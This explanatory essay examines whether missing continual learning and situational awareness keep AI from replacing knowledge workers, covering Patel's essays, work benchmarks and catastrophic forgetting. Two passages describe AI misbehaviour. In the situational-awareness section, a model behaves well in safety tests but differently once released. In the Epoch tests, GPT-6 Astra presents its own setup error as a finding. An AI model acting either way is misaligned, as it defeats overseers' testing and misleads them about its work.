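# Continual learning and situational awareness as obstacles to AI replacing knowledge workers

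## What is being claimed, and what do its terms mean?

Knowledge work is paid work that consists mainly of handling information, such as accounting, programming, legal drafting, editing and market research. A person can do most of it at a computer. Large language models, which are AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text and produce text, already do many of the tasks in these jobs. Forecasters disagree about when these systems will take over whole jobs. Some argue that the systems first need two abilities they lack: learning on the job (continual learning) and understanding the situation they are working in (situational awareness). They think both abilities may require far more computing power or new research ideas, and that AI will replace knowledge workers later than one would expect from new models' test scores.

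Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made a widely read version of this case twice in 2025. The first essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, appeared in June on the website of his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do any mental work a person can. Patel complains that a model never gets better than it was on the day the customer first opened it. He grants that it may start out better than the average person at many tasks, but it doesn't improve as a new employee does, by building up context, going back over mistakes and finding small efficiencies with practice. He estimated that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even though software would take over many individual tasks.

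Patel broadened this point in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), writing that a worker's day includes a hundred tasks that require judgment, situational awareness, and skills and context learned on the job. These tasks differ between people and from day to day, so no set of skills prepared in advance covers even one job. He also noted that AI companies pay for environments where models practice using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this practice would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills by themselves at work, and that if they are not, human-level AI is not close. Patel partly accepts the reply that it may be cheaper to teach a skill once, centrally, than to have every copy of a model relearn it for every customer, but he answers that most jobs depend heavily on company-specific knowledge.

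Patel's claim is about replacing knowledge workers, and he does not deny that models are useful. He also expects models to gain continual learning and situational awareness eventually, with very large effects.

### How a model is trained, released and used

An AI system trained on a large part of the internet may retain no trace of what it did yesterday because of how companies build and run it.

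A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they store what the model learns in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. Post-training then refines the model. One method trains it to imitate worked examples. Another, reinforcement learning (RL), has it attempt a task repeatedly and adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used in training, measured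 in floating-point operations (FLOP).

After the developer releases the model, its weights normally stay fixed. Running the finished model is called inference, and the arithmetic that each use takes is inference compute. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), developers update models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation. Such an update may include recent news, but ordinarily not what one manager explained in one office.

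The user can change what is in the context window, which is the text, images and other input that a model can take into account at once. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025 with a window of one million tokens. A token is a word or part of one, and a million tokens would hold ten copies of the first Harry Potter novel. A model can learn a good deal from what is in the window without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model given three reports in the house style will write a fourth in much the same style. In his own work, Patel noticed that a model's suggestions for an essay improved as he corrected them, but the improvement was gone when the session ended.

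The next session starts with the same weights and an empty window. According to the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the model can use what happened in earlier sessions only if it wrote notes and those notes go into the new window. The notes are fetched by the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, files, notes and a loop in which to act. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps in such a harness.

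The most quoted measure of agents, the time horizon, leaves all of this out. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the horizon of the best systems of late 2025 on software tasks at just over two hours at 50 per cent success, and at 25 minutes at 80 per cent. Newer models have passed both figures. But a time horizon describes single attempts in which the model has no experience from earlier tasks to draw on, so it could double even if the model did no better on its hundredth task for an employer than on its first.

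### Continual learning, narrow and broad

In plain terms, continual learning is the ability to keep improving throughout one's existence, as people do. Researchers disagree about which changes count.

The narrow sense of continual learning comes from work on neural networks that learn one task after another. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes the traditional question as how to learn task B without forgetting task A. Networks can lose task A through catastrophic forgetting, which happens when new training overwrites weights that the old task needed. In this sense, a system has learned something only if its weights have changed. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* uses the term this way to describe a process in which most of the network stays frozen while the provider trains a small set of added weights on new material.

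The broad sense of continual learning does not require the weights to change. In a footnote, Epoch AI notes that some definitions require training on new data, but it leaves the mechanism open because it is interested in whether a model can keep acting on new information. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes ability as moving outward from the weights to external memory and then to the context window, though it also argues that context alone cannot hold everything as tasks grow longer. *Panini* (2026) uses the term most broadly, counting even in-context learning. That is too broad for a question about jobs, because anything a model learns in a session is lost when the session ends unless it is stored.

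Suppose a model handles supplier invoices. Last week a manager told it that one supplier bills two projects on a single invoice and that the amounts have to be split, and the model wrote this in a file. Today the harness loads the file, and the model splits the invoice correctly. The model has learned in the broad sense but not the narrow one, because its weights have not changed and the knowledge would be gone if someone deleted the file. In the broad sense, existing products already have continual learning to some degree.

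The choice of definition determines what still has to be shown. Under the narrow definition, it is nearly true by design that released models do not learn, but someone then has to explain why an employer should care where the knowledge is kept. Under the broad one, the employer clearly has reason to care, but it is still unclear how much a model with notes improves, for how long, and at what kinds of work. That seems the better question to ask about jobs, and it calls for defining continual learning as lasting improvement from experience after release, without loss of earlier abilities, whether the change is in the weights or outside them.

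It is also closer to what Patel means. He considers the obvious fix, periodically summarizing a long session, but doubts it would work because he thinks summaries lose tacit knowledge, at least outside software. His objection is to how well notes work, so better notes might satisfy him. His standard is high, though. The AI must learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human does.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* makes the broad sense measurable. A system goes through a series of stages, each with its own training material and test. Between stages it may update itself in any way, such as by changing its weights, rewriting its instructions or writing to a memory, or it may do nothing. After every stage the researchers run all the tests again. They then compute two averages.

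- Backward transfer compares a test's score at the end of the series with its score right after the stage it belongs to. A negative value means forgetting.
- Forward transfer compares the score on a test just before the system trains on that stage with the score of the original, untouched model. A positive value means that earlier experience has helped with work the system had not yet practised.

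Suppose the invoice model gets 80 per cent of invoices right after a week's practice, and 65 per cent after a further month on payroll. Its backward transfer on invoices is minus 15 points. If the two jobs together have raised its first-day score on expense claims from 50 to 60 per cent, its forward transfer on expense claims is plus 10 points.

Neither average measures sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves from each example or attempt. This matters a great deal in an office, because a model that needs a thousand corrections may end up at the same level as a colleague who needs one, but the manager has only one to give.

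### Situational awareness

Patel uses the phrase *situational awareness* in passing and does not define it. The sense that best fits his sentence comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines and in organisations. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley divided situational awareness into three levels, each dependent on the ones below it. *Situational Awareness*, a page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, describes hers as the most widely adopted framework. The lowest level is perception, such as a pilot reading altitude and heading. The second is comprehension, which means combining those readings to understand what is going on. The third is projection, which means using that understanding to predict what will happen next if nobody acts.

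The levels apply fairly well to office work. An account manager notices that a client's finance director has dropped off an email thread. She takes it to mean that the contract renewal has gone back for approval, and she expects a request for a discount before the quarter ends. Nobody asked her to do any of this. A model told only to draft the renewal letter may write an excellent letter and miss all of it. The cause may be that nobody gave it access to the thread, or it may be a defect in the model, which read the thread but drew no conclusion from the director's absence.

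AI safety researchers use "situational awareness" in a different sense. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) calls a model situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, can recognise which of those stages it is in, and knows that these facts apply to itself. The paper illustrates the last condition using the example of an actor with amnesia who reads that Brad Pitt needs daily medication, but does nothing until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. Researchers worry that a model with this knowledge could behave well in a safety test and differently after release.

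*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warned against confusing situational awareness with awareness as philosophers or psychologists understand it. *AI Awareness* (2025) compares the classical tradition, a loop of perception, comprehension and projection, with newer tests of outcomes, such as whether a model can tell evaluation from deployment. Whether current models have the safety-relevant kind of awareness is disputed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence as conflicted, partly because a model that recognises a public test may just be remembering it.

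We can learn very little from a score on such tests about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A model could detect that it is being evaluated and still overlook the missing finance director, while another could handle the client well but be unable to identify its own stage of development.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used "situational awareness" in yet another sense as the title of a long 2024 essay. He applied it to the small number of people who, in his view, see how fast AI is advancing. The essay is relevant here for another term, the "drop-in remote worker", which means an AI that a company could hire for any remote job and bring up to speed as it would a person. Patel's two essays in effect give reasons why no model is that worker yet.

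### The argument in four premises

Laid out in steps, and with the point about computing power included, the argument is this:

1. Doing a whole knowledge-work job takes both continual learning and situational awareness.
2. Current AI systems lack both, or have them to a degree far below that of a competent employee.
3. Supplying them will take much more computing power, or ideas that researchers do not yet have.
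4. Neither will arrive soon.

If all four hold, AI will not replace knowledge workers soon. Any one of them can fail while the other three stand.

The premise about whole jobs would fail if companies could rearrange work so that few of the pieces needed either ability and a handful of people could do the pieces that did. Learning also may not be what holds models back at present. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, argued in a comment on Patel's June essay that other problems hold models back on most useful tasks. In programming, he thought models fell short mainly because they were poor agents or got confused.

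Whether current systems lack the two abilities depends on how well notes, memory files and long context windows turn out to work. One reader of the December essay suggested that in-context learning might become a form of continual learning once it is good enough, and that enough varied practice would produce agents that can work out unfamiliar situations as they go, writing notes to themselves.

The third premise offers two alternatives, and people emphasise different ones. Patel emphasises missing ideas, because he sees no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current kinds of models. Epoch AI gives more weight to hardware. It considers context windows of 10 billion tokens, 10,000 times the size of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and expects that using them affordably would take a lot of new hardware as well as better algorithms. Epoch still thinks these obstacles can be overcome, possibly quite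 soon, so one can accept the need for more computing power and still reject the pessimism about dates. Greenblatt doubts that a new idea is needed at all. He argues that models trained with RL are less sample-efficient than human learners and less reliable at judging whether they have done something well, but that both are differences of degree that are already shrinking.

"Soon" can be tested only if it has a date. Patel takes it to mean roughly the early to mid-2030s for human-level learning. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, replied to the June essay that AI will speed up AI research itself, so advances that seem to belong to 2032 could come years earlier. Patel finds this hard to believe. In December he asked how systems without a child's capacity to learn would discover the algorithm that people have been looking for since the mid-20th century. A reader answered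 that they would not have to discover it alone. If models can write the code and help analyse the experiments, ordinary research goes faster, and ten years of it might take two or three.

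## Why is doing tasks well not enough to do a job?

People tend to think of a job as its most visible task. Ege Erdil gave the example of travel agents in *AGI is still 30 years away*, a 2025 interview with Patel. Erdil and his fellow guest, Tamay Besiroglu, had founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. Erdil said that booking flights and hotels takes up only a small part of a travel agent's time, though most people think of it as the job. He thought AI would probably be able to book a flight by the end of that year, but he did not expect this to affect the economy much.

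Patel objected that the other things people do on a computer consist of steps like booking a flight. Erdil replied that everything a person does in the world also consists of body movements, which are simple individually but difficult to put together. He cited an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude played the video game Pokémon Red. Claude got stuck in a cave called Mount Moon for 48 hours, even though it would probably give a decent answer to a player who was stuck there and asked what to do.

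Putting steps together is hard because small error rates compound. If a model gets each of the hundred judgment calls in Patel's working day right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get through a whole day without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). At 99.9 per cent accuracy, that rises to about 90 per cent. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because most office mistakes do little harm or a colleague catches them, but that colleague has to be there and know the work. New employees may make more mistakes than the model at first, but after three months they have usually stopped making the common ones. A model that starts with a lower error rate but doesn't improve may therefore be a better choice than a new employee in the first week but a worse one within months.

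In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel says he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools around language models to help produce his podcast. He wanted them to rewrite automatic transcripts so that they read well, pick out clips worth posting, and write essays with him passage by passage. These short, self-contained language tasks should suit a language model better than almost any other office work, but he rates the models "5/10" at them. He says Claude 4 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, could technically rewrite a transcript, but he still paid a person to do it because the person learned what he liked. His editors had become very good by noticing many small things for themselves and thinking about what their audience responded to. He would consider the problem solved if an AI video editor understood the channel and its viewers as well after six months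 as a human hire would.

This is one employer's impression of models that newer ones have since replaced, and Patel does not measure how fast his editors improved. Greenblatt thought that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of the wanted work) with a little reinforcement learning would solve these particular tasks, and that an AI could probably even run the training itself. He thought no company had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product.

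### The cost of teaching every small skill

Patel answers that sort of reply in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* by describing a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's recent work included deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like them. The AI researcher said that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel does not dispute this, but he argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so somebody would have to build a training pipeline for this laboratory's macrophages and another for its next small task. He argues that these pipelines would cost more than they saved.

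Whether he is right depends on how often a task comes up and how long it stays the same. Suppose a technician spends an hour a week on the slides, and a specialist on the same pay needs 40 hours to collect labelled images, train a classifier and check it. The laboratory gets its money back after 40 weeks, but loses money if it changes its staining method after 20. A new colleague needs perhaps an afternoon with someone who knows the slides, and another half-hour when the stain changes.

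The calculation changes if AI systems do the specialist's 40 hours of work. A reader of the December essay went further and asked Patel to think of all of an AI company's agents together as the learner. With tens of thousands of copies at work, the collective could identify a skill it lacked, build practice environments for it, train on them and update every copy. It might need a thousand times as much data as a person and still learn the skill sooner, because so many copies would be gathering the data. The reader's example of a skill this method could not teach was winning a war, since no one can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

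That objection is a good one for skills that many employers need, such as preparing a tax return or running a payroll. It is weaker for the macrophages, because only one laboratory has those slides. So the dispute is partly about how much of a typical job is specific to one employer, which neither Patel nor his critics measure.

### Two benchmarks of professional work

Researchers have built tests that come much closer to paid work than exam questions do. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a set of professional tasks that experts devised. A month later the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a set of freelance projects that clients had paid for. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the two and is the source of most of the design details below.

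| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Where the work comes from | Experts wrote tasks typical of 44 occupations | Freelancers supplied projects they had sold on Upwork |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 240 |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual product | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, design |
| What counts as success | Expert prefers the AI's work or calls a tie | Judges find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's |
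| Best result at launch | Claude Opus 4.1, close to human level | Manus, 2.5% |
| Best result in February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 74% | Claude Opus 4.6, 4% |

For GDPval, OpenAI chose mostly digital occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that the experts had at least four years of experience in their field, and 14 on average. Graders compared the products without knowing which came from a person. The win rate of OpenAI's own models rose from roughly 10 to 35 per cent in about a year. In November 2026, OpenAI gave results on GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than the model before it.

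A score of 74 per cent does not mean that a model can do three-quarters of an account manager's job. In one GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to send a prospective client a quote. The model receives the request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and produces an Excel file. Everything it needs is in the files provided or on the web, and it has one attempt. It cannot ask the client a question and has no history with the client to remember. Such a task includes nothing like the earlier example of the finance director who drops off an email thread. Transformer noticed that models appeared to do worse in occupations where people build up connections slowly, read between the lines of what a client wants, or make judgment calls that go beyond the data.

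Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025) is a harder and more realistic test. It consists of 240 projects, selected from 550 collected from 358 freelancers because they were complete and of professional quality. Half the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. One of the longest in the public sample requires an agent to build a 3D model of a set of earbuds from photographs and make five animations of its features. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work, and the automation rate is the share of projects they accept. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that, at the launch, the agent Manus had the highest rate, at 2.5 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest, at 0.8 per cent.

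These numbers rose quickly. Within eight months of the launch, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Some of the rise must be due to better testing conditions. At first each agent had one hour per project, often without suitable software installed. In the newer runs it had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client might. But Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4 per cent with a longer time limit and more software, so much of the later rise probably reflects better models.

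The two benchmarks differ in too many other ways for the gap between 74 and 4 per cent to measure the gap between tasks and jobs. RLI projects take four times as long and mostly need visual or audio work, which models generally do less well than text. Length alone does not seem to explain the low scores, because the Center for AI Safety found that success on the RLI did not fall as projects got longer. Models failed at some quick work, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some coding that would take a person hours.

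The Center for AI Safety's published examples also look more like poor craftsmanship than a failure to learn how the client works. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and Fable 5 gave the ring crude, rounded prongs. Another wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model of the room. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was a misshapen block without textures. A competent freelancer would have avoided both mistakes even on the first day with a client.

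Neither benchmark tests a model in the same job for months. The RLI excludes projects that need direct contact with the client or evaluation over a long period, which are the projects where a worker would have to learn what the client wants and remember it. Brand and Burnham conclude that even a perfect score would not show that AI could fully take over a digital profession. They expect professionals to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers had begun to do.

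### Tasks from inside one organisation

In a test closer to a real job, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried AI on tasks from his own work in February 2026. One was to move an article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter. The agent moved some of the text but handled the footnotes badly. Ho estimated a 10 per cent chance that an AI would complete the whole task by the end of 2026, and a 50 per cent chance by mid-2028. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, he writes that he does not expect to lose his job by the time AI can do the tasks he tested.

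*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended this to five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research, and graded models against the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including two newer ones from the same families, and again none reached the employee standard.

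Two of the failures are directly relevant to the abilities Patel describes. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still made a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a clean and simple one. The model either did not learn from the examples what Epoch wants or could not act on it. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A researcher who understood the situation would have suspected the setup first. The test is small and comes from one unusual employer, but it is better evidence for the first premise than either of the large benchmarks because it uses work from an organisation with its own habits and standards.

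So someone can think very highly of current models and still not expect them to do a job. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He says this definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

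### Are companies slow, or are the models not good enough?

Although AI models do many tasks well, companies are not using them everywhere. Patel infers that this is because AI cannot yet do the work, and he dismisses as "cope" the common explanation that new technology always spreads slowly. He quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into the economy at once, and says that true AGI could do whatever they do. Patel thinks such an AI would be easier to take on than any person, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes. Employers also find out whether a person is any good only after hiring them, whereas a company with a good AI worker could simply start another copy. Companies hire people all the time despite these difficulties, so he reasons that they would hire AI too if it could do the work.

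Byrnes's comparison of AI to a skilled immigrant works well for an AI that can fill an existing job, because the company hardly has to change. It works less well for an AI that can do only 60 per cent of the duties. The company then has to find out which duties those are, split the job, give the rest to other people and arrange for the AI's work to be checked. It must also decide who is responsible for mistakes, and whether an agent may read emails from outsiders who expected only a person to see them. This takes time, and a company may reasonably put it off if next year's model will need a different arrangement.

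Companies need to reorganise because the models are incomplete, and reorganising is slow, so slow companies and inadequate models are not really competing explanations for the low use of AI. Patel is right that low use is evidence against there being a drop-in remote worker. But it is much weaker evidence about which ability is missing, because bad prongs on a ring would put off a client just as surely as a failure to learn.

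How people used AI in 2026 fits this fairly well. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI reached about 53 per cent of the population within three years of entering the mass market, faster than personal computers or the internet. So reluctance to try the technology is not what holds companies back. But the polling in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* shows that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. Some of what it produces makes extra work. In a 2025 survey by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory, reported by Jones, 40 per cent of 1,150 American workers said that in the past month they had received poor AI-generated work that they or a colleague then had to redo.

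Epoch's own experience slightly supports Patel's view. Hong and colleagues had to remove one task, making basic charts, from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch partly automated that step in its daily work soon afterwards, though a small research organisation that studies AI is probably much more willing to adopt it than most employers.

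Freelance work is another check, because a client can give the next project to an AI without reorganising anything. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was moving between kinds of freelance service and that projects related to AI had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies have an interest in that result, but it is roughly what one would expect if AI were taking over pieces of projects and clients were paying people to put the pieces together.

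### What revenue can show

Patel's main evidence is how little AI companies earn compared with knowledge workers. He puts the wages of all knowledge workers at tens of trillions of dollars a year and says that companies would spend trillions on AI if it could do the same work. In December 2025 he wrote that the AI labs' revenue was four orders of magnitude short. Taken literally, that would put their revenue at a few billion dollars a year, but he gives no revenue figure to support it. The gap was closing, since Stanford HAI found that revenue at the leading companies grew at historically fast rates in 2025. Patel expects the models to bring in hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. That would still leave revenue about two orders of magnitude below wages, and he does not think all knowledge work would be automated by then.

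Revenue is an awkward measure of ability because it depends on price. If an AI did a job that pays 80,000 dollars and competition pushed its price down to 4,000, the laboratories would collect a twentieth of the wages they had replaced. Prices do seem to be falling. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5 per cent of the estimated cost per task, and it cut the price per token by a fifth compared with GPT-6 Astra. Revenue also leaves out the value users get beyond what they pay, which Stanford HAI estimates had reached 172 billion dollars a year for American consumers of generative AI by early 2026. Even if AI eventually replaced most knowledge workers, laboratory revenue might never come near the old wage bill.

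Patel also explains low revenue in a way that does not depend on learning. In much white-collar work, the top few per cent of workers contribute a large share of the value, and one weak contribution can spoil a joint product. A model that matches the median employee may therefore earn much less than its test scores suggest. For the same reason, he expects a sharp effect once models match the best people.

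He admits that sceptics like him keep moving the goalposts, and defends doing so. If someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he says, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It did not, so he concluded that jobs involve more than he had realised. This is reasonable once or twice, but people risk blaming any shortfall in revenue on whichever ability they already think is missing. They cannot tell from revenue alone whether a model lacks the ability to learn or the ability to make a decent 3D model.

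### Could models that never learn still remove many jobs?

Greenblatt based his objection, that something other than learning holds models back on most useful tasks, partly on programming. In mid-2025 he judged that models could not match a programmer who had three hours, which is too short for much learning about an employer. The failures on the RLI support him, since most projects fell short of professional quality even with a complete brief. But his objection is about what holds models back first. As models stop making mistakes that a new freelancer would avoid on day one, more of the remaining difference between them and an experienced employee will come from what the employee has learned on the job. Greenblatt agrees that such learning is very useful, and he doubts that white-collar work would be automated on a massive scale without further progress in AI.

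Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, take a more radical view. Bricken told Patel that even if progress stalled completely, he would expect AI to automate white-collar tasks within five years, because collecting data on them would be so valuable and so easy. Patel replied with his estimate that less than 25 per cent of white-collar employment would disappear. He accepts that models would do many subtasks "somewhat satisfactorily", but he does not think a company could use them as employees.

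Bricken's view is more plausible if a model is specialised in stages. A company could train a general model on legal work, then on the law of one country, then on the files of one large firm, then on the needs of a department. Each stage would add some of the local knowledge that Patel says is missing, and notes and long context windows might supply part of the rest. Few companies have reason to do this while a better general model appears every few months. If progress stopped, the investment would keep its value for longer. Specialisation would also pay off more for a firm with thousands of lawyers than for a podcast with a few editors, but a large share of white-collar workers work in large organisations.

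The argument from whole jobs also has a gap, because a company can cut jobs without completely replacing any one worker. Suppose ten people process invoices and spend 60 per cent of their hours on work that a model can do. The remaining work is enough for four people. Checking the model's output might take a quarter of the time that the routine work used to take, which adds enough work for another one and a half. The company now needs the equivalent of five and a half people instead of ten, even though no AI has learned anything on the job. But if cheaper processing brought in twice as many invoices, the company would need eleven.

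Whether a fixed model could remove a quarter of white-collar jobs thus depends on what the model can do, but also a good deal on how easily companies can divide the work, how much checking it needs and how much demand grows. The answer also depends on whether one counts the jobs displaced or, as Patel does, the fall in white-collar employment. AI could displace more than a quarter of existing jobs while employment fell by much less, because workers who lose their jobs may find other white-collar ones.

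So far the visible job losses are small. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted more than 100,000 job cuts in the first half of 2026 that companies directly attributed to AI. That is fewer than one in a thousand of the more than 150 million people working in the United States. The count leaves out people whom companies never hired because a model did the work, and it includes any cuts that companies blamed on AI rather than admit to falling sales. It also can't be used to test Patel's 25 per cent estimate, which assumed that AI progress had stopped in June 2025 and companies could only use the models they already had.

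## Why is it hard for a neural network to keep learning?

A company could try to make its model learn on the job by continuing to train it, say every night on that day's work. The developer produced the model by training it, and more training would teach it the new material. But the model might get worse at things it could do the day before, and after enough nights it might stop learning well. Even if engineers prevented both problems, a person or a system would still have to work out what the model should learn from each day's work.

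### Forgetting in a model with two weights

Suppose a tiny model estimates how many days an invoice will take to pay. It adds its first weight if the invoice needs a manager's signature, and its second weight if the invoice covers two projects. Both weights are 1, so the model correctly estimates one day for an invoice that only needs a signature.

Then an invoice arrives that needs a signature and also covers two projects. The model estimates two days, but payment takes four. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight to reduce the error, in proportion to the weight's influence on the estimate. Both weights had the same influence here, so with a suitable step size both go from 1 to 2, and the model correctly estimates four days. But it now estimates two days for the ordinary invoice, which it used to get right.

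A first weight of 1 and a second weight of 3 would fit both invoices, and training on the two together would have found those values. The model forgot the first invoice because it was then trained on the second alone, and nothing kept the first weight from changing. The same can happen in a network with billions of weights, most of which play a part in many tasks.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed what became the classic remedy, elastic weight consolidation. After a network has learned task A, the method estimates how important each weight is to that task. While the network learns task B, training minimises this quantity:

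L(w) = L_B(w) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − aᵢ)²

L_B is the error on the new task, wᵢ is the current value of weight i, and aᵢ is its value at the end of task A. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, which is roughly how sharply the error on task A rises when that weight changes. It comes from a statistical quantity called the Fisher information. λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for the weights that matter more.

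The estimate for the ordinary invoice depends only on the first weight, so only that weight gets a spring. Training then ends with the weights at 1 and 3, and both estimates are right. If both weights had equally stiff springs (with F and λ set to 1), training would end with both at about 1.67. The model would then wrongly estimate 1.67 days for the ordinary invoice and 3.33 for the second.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw much the same in a network that read handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a new way for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the old tasks. Holding every weight equally close to its old value preserved those tasks fairly well but left too little freedom to learn the next one. Holding the weights that mattered most to the old tasks more tightly than the rest let the network learn a long series with only a modest rise in errors. On sets of ten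 Atari games, a network with ordinary training never learned to play more than one game, while one trained with this second method could play several.

The method makes the network less flexible, because every task adds springs. After the second invoice, both weights matter. Suppose invoices that cover two projects but need no signature take five days. The second weight would then have to be 5, which would spoil the estimate the model has just learned. A large network takes longer to reach this point, but it also gets stiffer with each task. The springs also preserve habits that are no longer right, so a company that changed its payment procedure would have to train against them. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that the original derivation covers only two tasks, and that researchers have questioned whether the penalty suits longer series.

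### Stability and plasticity

A neural network must be stable enough to keep what it has learned and plastic enough to learn something new, which researchers call the stability-plasticity dilemma. Fixing the network's weights would prevent forgetting, but it would also prevent learning. Even when their weights are free to change, ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and was tested on new pictures of them. It then moved on to another pair. The tasks did not get harder, and the network never had to remember old pairs, so a falling score meant it had become worse at learning. Networks scored up to 88 per cent on the early tasks. By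 the 2,000th task, they did no better than a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixels.

In the same study, researchers trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk. Each time they changed the friction of the floor, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm performed worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, the ant improved for about three million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt. Most of the network's units had gone dormant by then.

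Prakash, He and colleagues offer an explanation in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. Training can be pictured as moving downhill on a landscape whose height is the network's error. They find that by the time a new task begins, this landscape has lost most of its useful curvature, so gradient descent makes little progress.

Loss of plasticity looks easier to fix than forgetting. Penalising large weights helped a lot in the ImageNet experiment. The best method was continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny share of the least-used units at every step. Networks trained this way seemed able to keep learning indefinitely.

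It is also unclear how far the result applies to language models, which Dohare and colleagues did not test because a single training run would have cost millions of dollars. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen points out that standard parts of language model training, such as layer normalisation and a penalty on large weights, can reduce the loss of the ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues agree that the penalty helps, but found that normalisation made the problem worse in their networks. Lampinen also mentions researchers who attribute the problem to abrupt switches between artificial tasks. The ant whose floor never changed is evidence against that explanation, although the ant's own changing behaviour did alter the experience it learned from.

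### How badly do large language models forget?

Developers already train language models in successive stages on very different material. Lampinen argues that this would not work if large models suffered badly from forgetting or loss of plasticity.

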